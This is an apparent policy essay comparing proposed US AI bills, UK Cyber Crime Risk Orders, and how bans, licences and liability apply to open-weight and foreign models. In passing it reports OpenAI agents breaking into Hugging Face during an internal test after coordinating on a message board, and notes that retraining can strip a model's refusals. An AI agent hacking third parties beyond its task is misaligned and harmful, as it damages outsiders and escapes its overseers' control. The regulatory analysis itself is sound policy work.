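Members of Congress have proposed several such systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compared the main ones. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law. They differ on whether a developer needs approval before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for advanced models, so an overworked regulator would delay releases by doing nothing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on the power to block, so a model could come out if the regulator didn't act, and it would not set binding federal safety standards.

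Approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would cover internal testing by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who knew about the agents' message board in June might have asked for the tests to stop, although OpenAI's own staff knew about it and let the tests continue.

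The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would cover cases the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act misses, where an agent hacks someone and no human meant it to. Hugging Face would presumably not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in, or perhaps even that anyone was careless. But a careful company might pay as much as a reckless one, depending on what defences Congress allowed. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

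### Controlling the person

A state can also restrict a particular person's use of a tool without restricting the tool itself. In May 2026 the British government proposed Cyber Crime Risk Orders as part of its planned reform of the Computer Misuse Act. *Cyber law update in King’s Speech 2026* (Rowe, 2026) says they are meant to place controls on the behaviour of cyber criminals. They would be civil orders, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* says they could apply to people suspected of cybercrime as well as those convicted of it. The government could, for example, let a court limit which devices or online services a person uses.

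Police chiefs say the orders would fill two gaps. Courts can already make serious crime prevention orders, but not against anyone under 18, and some computer misuse offences do not count as serious enough. The first gap matters because hackers often start young. Adam Mudd, the booter operator, began offending at 16, when a court could not have imposed a serious crime prevention order on him. An early order might have suited him better than the detention he later received.

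The security engineer Alec Muffett objects to the plan. In *UK Government King's Speech proposes "Cyber ASBO"*, he compares the orders to anti-social behaviour orders, which British courts used from 1999 to ban individuals from otherwise lawful behaviour, with prison for those who disobeyed. He predicts that Parliament will end up with a general power to silence people who talk about cryptography and security. An order forbidding someone to "discuss hacking techniques" would indeed stop a teenager from attending a security conference as well as joining a criminal forum.

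How serious this problem becomes will depend on the evidence a court requires. For anti-social behaviour orders, the House of Lords decided in 2002 that magistrates had to be sure the past behaviour had happened, as in a criminal trial, although the proceedings were civil. If a court could restrict a suspect on weaker evidence, the proposed orders would catch some of the good-faith researchers the promised statutory defence is meant to protect. The government has not published a draft, so the standard of proof is unknown.

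In other respects the orders burden honest people less than any ban or licence, because they affect only people a court has singled out. They would be hard to enforce for AI systems. A court could forbid a convicted hacker from using AI for coding, but the major chatbots do not check most users' identities, and the police would need to inspect the hacker's devices to find a model running on them.

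### Open-weight models and suppliers abroad

Bans, licenses and restrictions differ in how much control they give a state over a model that anyone can copy or a company outside its territory.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Supplier abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Possession ban | Applies to every holder, but police must search private computers to find copies | Applies to customers at home |
| Export licence | Weak in the United States, where published software is generally exempt | None over foreign products, since nothing leaves the country |
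| Approval before release | Effective only before the first publication | Effective only if the supplier wants to sell in the country |
| Developer liability | Applies to the original developer; people who alter copies may be anonymous | Depends on enforcing a judgment abroad |
| Order against a person | Applies, but no company can help to enforce it | Little effect on hackers abroad |

Approval before release matters most for open-weight models because a release cannot be reversed. Commerce restored access to Fable 5 after 18 days and could have restricted it again, and Anthropic could change its filters in the meantime. If Anthropic had published the model's parameters, neither could have recalled or changed the copies. A regulator deciding whether to approve an open model would also need to judge what people could do with it after retraining, which can remove its refusals. That is much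 harder than judging whether the released version answers dangerous requests.

Rules on domestic companies can also send customers abroad. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a customer who needed to find software flaws could have turned to Kimi K2.7, which, in Anthropic's tests, found the same flaws. The American government has no direct power over the Beijing company that makes Kimi. It could ban Americans from using the model, but that would stop law-abiding security teams and have little effect on criminals.

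Some British measures apply outside the country. The offence on child abuse image generators covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, and it makes directors personally liable if they consented to a company's offence. It doesn't cover a foreign seller who works entirely abroad. For such sellers, the Crime and Policing Act lets courts order the suspension of domain names and internet addresses. Police have tried something similar with websites that sell cyberattacks, but about half of those seized in the first wave came back.
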